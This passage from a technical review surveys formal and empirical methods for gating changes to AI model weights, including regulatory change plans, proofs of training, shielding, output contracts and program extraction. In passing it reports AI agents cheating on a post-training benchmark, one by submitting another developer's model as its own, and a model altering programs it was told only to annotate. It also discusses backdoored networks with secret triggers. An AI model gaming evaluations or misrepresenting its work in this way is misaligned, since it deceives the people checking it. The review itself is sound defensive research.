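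Nobody in this sample accepts the weights of a general-purpose model on the basis of a proof. This is good evidence that developers do not currently find such proofs available or worth the effort, but poor evidence that the proofs are impossible. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine also accept Python code on test scores alone, even though systems such as L3M have shown that people can prove useful properties of code. The sample also includes only what researchers and companies have published, and a company could run formal checks on part of a model without mentioning them.

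### Medicine and aviation

Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to update a model that they have already approved. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts for devices that use AI:

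- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

For a model that looks for tumours in X-rays, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a reserved set of images. The manufacturer proposes and tests each update, and can install it without asking the FDA again if it stays within the plan. The FDA accepts the test before anyone knows what the new weights will be, so the manufacturer can't choose an easier one after seeing the results. The behaviour of the agents in PostTrainBench and the alignment study shows that this precaution is necessary. The test is still empirical, and the plan works because the model has a narrow task with answers that doctors can check.

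Aviation authorities have been more reluctant to let approved models change. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance the same year for models that developers train in advance and then freeze, and deferred guidance for models that learn in operation. Changing a frozen model's weights creates a new version of the product, which the manufacturer has to show is safe again.

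Freezing the model also suits formal verification, because a proof about one set of weights stays valid until someone changes them. In 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint study of how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft. Aviation has some of the clearest specifications for networks, such as those for the ACAS Xu networks. If a manufacturer retrained one of those small networks, it could formally check the new weights against the same specifications within minutes.

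## Formal checks on the training run, the outputs or an extracted program

The networks used in aircraft have specifications to meet, but nobody can write a specification for everything a language model does. Some researchers therefore apply proofs to something easier to specify than the weights: the training run that produced them, the network's outputs, or a program that computes the same thing as the network.

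### Proofs about the training run

An ordinary program carries out training, so people can prove theorems about it. The program adjusts weights along a gradient, which gives the direction in which the error changes fastest, and programmers can easily make mistakes in the code that calculates the gradient. In 2017 Selsam, Liang and Dill built Certigrad, a training system in Lean, and proved that its gradients are correct on average, assuming exact arithmetic. The theorem holds for any training data, including code with security holes, so it does not prevent a model from learning to write such code.

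A gate may also need to know that a given set of weights really came from the approved program and data. If the gate controls the computer, it can run the training itself. Cryptographic proofs of training are for cases where it can't, for example because a company keeps its data secret or because the training ran on a machine that nobody trusts. They work roughly like this:

1. The trainer publishes a commitment to the data and the starting weights. This is a short string that fixes them without revealing them.
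2. The trainer runs the training and keeps the intermediate values.
3. Software turns every training step into equations. For the simplest algorithm, the main one is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t,\,\text{batch}_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, *L* for the error on one batch of examples and η for the size of the step.

4. The trainer produces a short proof that the committed values satisfy all the equations. The proof reveals nothing else about them, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing.

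The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a training run is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare how much computation several systems need. One, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, although checking the proof takes only 0.13 seconds. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take about ten days. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step for a language model with 7 billion weights would take about a week.

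*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof system for LoRA-style fine-tuning. A valid proof shows that the trainer used no forbidden examples, applied every update in order, did not change the training settings and stayed within the data policy's quotas. Requiring such a proof would have exposed some of the cheating in PostTrainBench. For instance, the agent that submitted a developer's finished assistant model as its own could not have proved that it produced those weights by running its training script on the base model.

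However, an honest training run can produce a bad model. The Qwen model that was fine-tuned on lists of numbers came to favour Donald Trump, but the researchers could have supplied a valid proof of its training, because they followed their procedure exactly and the lists contained only numbers.

The proof also depends on where the data came from. Like earlier work on proofs of training, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes an authenticated dataset and does not cover attacks in which the trainer forges it. *ZKPROV* (2025) relies on a designated authority to approve datasets. A self-improving agent such as SEAL writes its own training data, so a proof of training would establish only that the agent had trained on that data.

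Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model scores, which avoids the computation needed to prove each step. An auditor first fixes the scoring formula, and the trainer then commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, so the trainer cannot adapt the weights to them. The trainer then proves that the committed weights achieve a certain score on those texts. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 word pieces, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 131 seconds and checking takes under half a second. They timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the results, so they have not yet produced a complete proof for a real model of this size. The method uses a copy of the weights rounded to integers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

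Here the trainer proves a test result, which is useful if the auditor cannot see the weights. A gate that can run the model itself and keep its test questions secret would provide as much information without cryptography.

### Differential privacy and certified unlearning

Some guarantees about training hold whatever weights result. The best known is differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the outcome. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and for any set *S* of possible weights,

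$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. The program calculates a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, sums them and adds random noise. Because no example can contribute more than the fixed length to the sum, the noise hides whether any one example was included. The privacy proof covers the procedure, so a gate that has checked the procedure once does not need to inspect the weights after each run.

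People mainly use differential privacy to protect personal data, but it also limits how much each training example can change the probability of a given behaviour. Let *S* contain all the weights with which the archive agent's model recommends a certain law firm. Suppose that ε is 0.1, δ is small enough to ignore, and training on clean data leads to such weights 1% of the time. If someone plants one example that praises the firm, the probability rises to at most 1.1%. With ten planted examples, it can rise by a factor of *e*¹, to 2.7%. With a hundred, the factor is *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, so the bound no longer restricts the probability. Differential privacy can therefore protect against a few bad examples, but it would not have helped in the original experiment on emergent misalignment, where every example was bad.

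The guarantee also requires real randomness, because a trainer who could choose the noise could cancel its effect. According to Liang and colleagues, a system called Confidential-DPproof can prove that training was differentially private, but doing so takes about 100 hours for a simple classifier with 41,000 weights.

Certified unlearning gives a similar guarantee for removing data. In 2020 Guo, Goldstein, Hannun and van der Maaten defined it as an update after which the weights are statistically almost the same as if the developer had retrained without the removed example. The definition uses an inequality like the one for differential privacy, but it applies in both directions and compares the updated model with a retrained one. For linear classifiers, they estimate how much the best weights would shift if one example were removed, then adjust the weights by that amount. Random noise in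 the original training hides the small remaining error. Their proof requires an error function with a single lowest point, which deep networks generally don't have. The proof can still apply to a deep network's last layer if the other layers stay fixed.

Most unlearning methods for language models come without such a certificate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A certificate would rule out hidden traces of the listed texts, but the model could still know the same facts from other texts. The certificate also would not establish that a model retrained without the listed texts is safe.

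### Checking each output against a rule

A gate can also limit the effects of the model's outputs without checking the weights, much as L3M's tokens limit what a tool can access. This works best when someone can state exactly which outputs are acceptable.

Take a warehouse cart that moves towards a wall. It is *d* metres away and travels at *v* metres per second. Its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/4 metres to stop. Once a second, a neural network proposes an acceleration *a*. A few lines of ordinary code allow the proposal only if the cart could still stop in time afterwards:

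$$d-\left(v+\frac{a}{2}\right)\;\ge\;\frac{(v+a)^2}{4}$$

The left side is the distance remaining after one second, and the right side is the distance the cart would then need to stop. If the inequality fails, the code applies the brakes fully instead.

Suppose the cart is 20 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second, and the network proposes an acceleration of 2. After one second the cart would be 13 metres away at 8 metres per second, and it would need 16 metres to stop. The code rejects the proposal and brakes, which leaves the cart 15 metres away at 4 metres per second, with a stopping distance of 4 metres. It would have accepted an acceleration of 1, because the cart would then be 13.5 metres away and need 12.25 metres to stop.

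The proof that the cart never hits the wall is short. Assume that it can stop in time now, so that *d* ≥ *v*²/4. If the code accepts a proposal, the cart can also stop in time one second later, because that is what the rule requires. If the code brakes instead, then *a* = −2 and the inequality becomes

$$d-v+1\;\ge\;\frac{v^2}{4}-v+1$$

This simplifies to *d* ≥ *v*²/4, which is the assumption. (If the cart stops within the second, it stops within *v*²/4 metres.) So a cart that can stop in time at the start will always be able to stop in time.

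The proof does not depend on the weights, so it remains valid even if the agent retrains the network every night. It would also remain valid if the network always proposed full speed, but the cart would then keep braking and get little work done. The rule makes every weight change safe in this one respect but does not establish which changes are better, so the agent still needs tests to decide which weights to keep.

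In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, researchers call this method shielding. *RECREG* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, an older design in which a trusted controller takes over when a more complex one might cause harm. A person can work out the rule for the cart by hand. For more complicated systems, tools such as Tempest, which *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends, can use a safety requirement and a model of the environment to calculate which actions to block.

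The proof depends on the accuracy of that model. On a wet floor, the cart's brakes might work half as well. Under the rule, the cart is safe at 6 metres per second when it is 9 metres from the wall, but it would now need 18 metres to stop. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this kind of uncertainty by requiring safety in the worst of a set of possible environments. When the system learns the set from experience, the guarantee holds with high probability.

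### Contracts for language models

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, apply the same idea to self-improving agents. Their system works in several steps:

1. A person writes a specification for the whole agent.
2. A language model writes the agent's program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It attaches a contract to every call to a neural network.
3. Dafny's verifier checks that the program meets the specification if every call meets its contract.
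4. The system fine-tunes the networks to improve their scores.

When the finished agent runs, ordinary code checks each response from a network against its contract. If a response fails, the network gets a list of the conditions it broke and tries again, up to five times in all. If every attempt fails, the agent uses a fallback, a piece of ordinary code that provably meets the contract. Together these steps establish that

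$$\Phi(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\Psi(x,\,f_\theta(x))\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and all weights } \theta$$

where Φ and Ψ are again the conditions on the input and the output. A certified box covers only weights near the old ones, while this theorem covers every possible setting.

One example shows how limiting a network's output can guarantee a property of the whole program. The agent has to find a formula that fits noisy data and never falls below √*x* when *x* is at least 1. Its program uses *ax*ᵈ, where two small networks supply *a* and *d*. Contracts keep *a* between 1 and 1.5 and *d* between 0.5 and 0.8, and the fallback moves any other value to the nearest limit. Since *a* is at least 1 and *x*ᵈ is at least √*x* for all those exponents, the requirement holds whatever the networks produce. Training settled on *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, very close to the true formula.

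The most relevant test for weight changes used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on school mathematics problems. The contract required every answer to be a well-formed mathematical expression. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%. No answer violated the contract before or after fine-tuning, and the change required no new proof. The test had only about 50 questions, so the gain is about six more correct answers. About a third of the fine-tuned model's answers were still wrong, though they satisfied the contract.

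In another test, the agent handled customer service for a shop and an airline. The contract checked each action against company policy, taking earlier actions into account, so that the agent could not, for example, grant a refund to an ineligible customer. Without the contract, Qwen3-8B broke a rule in 76% of conversations for the shop and 68% for the airline. With Banerjee and colleagues' system, it broke none and solved 54% and 53% of the customers' problems, up from 11% and 13%. The weights did not change in this test, because fine-tuning on such long conversations would have taken too many resources. The fallback produced the final output in 16% of cases for the shop and 22% for the airline.

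The contract can also prevent cheating. When Banerjee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add notes to programs so that Dafny could verify them, 8.1% of its outputs on one benchmark broke the rules, typically by altering the program. Their contract allows Claude only to add notes, and its fallback returns the original program.

These guarantees assume that the checking functions are correct, that the stated facts about them are true, and that the tool that translates Dafny into Python preserves the program's meaning. The contracts also don't limit how many calls the agent makes or how much it spends.

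A contract for the archive agent could require every quotation in an answer to appear word for word in the cited document. If the model failed five times, the fallback could list the relevant passages without an answer. The contract would rule out invented quotations after any amount of fine-tuning, but an answer can quote accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. A contract could also enforce the rule against deleting anything the user has not named. Harmful medical advice is much harder to block this way, since a contract would need a formula that separates bad advice from good.

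### Programs extracted from networks

If someone could translate a network into a program with modules and contracts, verifying it might be easier. Two proofs are then necessary. The first is that the program *P* meets the specification. The second is that the translation is faithful, meaning that the network *f* never differs from the program by more than some ε:

$$|f(x)-P(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every input } x$$

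If one proof shows that the program's output never exceeds 1.1, and a second shows that the network's output is always within 0.1 of the program's, then the network's output never exceeds 1.2. Without the second proof, the first proves nothing about the network. Testing can't replace the second proof, because a network with a backdoor could agree with the program on a million test inputs and differ only when the input contains a secret phrase. If the program is run instead of the network, only the first proof is needed, but the program has to do the job as well as the network did.

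In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs from small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, reduces a trained network to a finite state machine, then searches for short formulas that describe the transitions between states. MIPS produced working Python programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers can be translated exactly into RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The proof relies on a simplifying assumption about how the network rescales its internal values. The exact program is too long to use, because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers, and the number of paths grows exponentially with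 depth. Huang and colleagues therefore remove the parts that seem to make no difference. The result is often short and readable, but they count it as faithful if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of test inputs, so a proof about the short program could fail to apply to the network on up to one test input in ten. The method also failed on networks that had not learned to handle inputs longer than those in their training data.

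Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, instead design a transformer whose internal steps are close to a program's, which makes extraction easier. This would not help with an existing language model.

The closest match so far between a network and a program extracted from it is in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), where the network was itself written as a program. GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the computer game Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then translated the weights into Python without running the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This doesn't prove that they always match, but a proof looks feasible. The network ignores the bricks, so its move depends only on the positions of the ball, its trail and the paddle. On a 10 ×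 10 board, these have at most 100,000 combinations, and a computer could check them all.

Only 815 of this network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and they act like switches, whereas nearly all the weights matter in a trained network for the same game. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a simple program. That network was right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Extraction seems to work best where a person could have specified the program anyway, which is rarely the case when fine-tuning a language model.

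### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to use an explanation of a network without having to trust it. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found from the weights that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copy whatever they attend to.

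The simplest way to prove how often such a network is right is to run it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to find much shorter proofs:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's three main parts separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
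| Use more of the explanation to skip further cases | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Each proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Gross and colleagues proved that this holds for any weights in a network of this design. A gate could repeat the calculation after every update and accept the new weights if the guaranteed accuracy was high enough. If training had led the network to work in some other way, the gate might reject an update that met the required accuracy, but it would not accept one that fell short.

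This is a formal gate for weight changes, and unlike robustness proofs, it covers accuracy over the whole range of inputs. But it requires an exact definition of the right answer, and these networks have only 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues also found that the worst-case allowances for the unexplained parts compound, much as interval bounds do in a deep network, so the guaranteed accuracy could quickly fall to zero.

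In *Fine-tuning a coding model to bypass the difficulty of verifying attention layers*, independent researcher Samuel Gélineau seeks funding for a project that aims to get past the size limit. The proposal is on Manifund, a website where donors support such projects. Gélineau plans to train a coding model to turn weights into code that a program can analyse, even if people cannot read it. Gélineau would use the analysis during training to produce networks with a proved safety property, such as never hiding their abilities in a test. The project has no results yet, and Gélineau warns that the translation may be too hard or the code unusable. The proposal also includes no method for proving that the code matches the weights, and without one the safety property would be proved only for the code.

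At 20,486 weights, the Breakout network is among the largest that anyone has translated whole. Qwen3-8B has about 400,000 times as many.

### Readable neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in a large language model, the single units inside its layers, can be understood individually. Many researchers had believed this was impossible because networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, with 2 to 4% still unexplained.

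Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

Some researchers question the wider conclusion. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

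Even if Cammarata is right, a description of a neuron is not a specification that the neuron provably meets. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond strongly to a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong responses with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be recovered after switching the neuron off. These results are good for descriptions of a sentence or two, but a proof in the style of Gross and colleagues would have to assume the worst about what the descriptions miss, for every neuron in every layer. It would also have to assume the worst about the neurons that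 nobody can explain, and 2% of the neurons in a model the size of Qwen3-32B would be tens of thousands.

Readable neurons may be more useful for deciding what to test. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the fine-tuning had hidden. Reading the weights alone has revealed less so far. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of small language models as plain text, and it picked out a malicious LoRA-style addition in 23 of 32 cases. However, it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.
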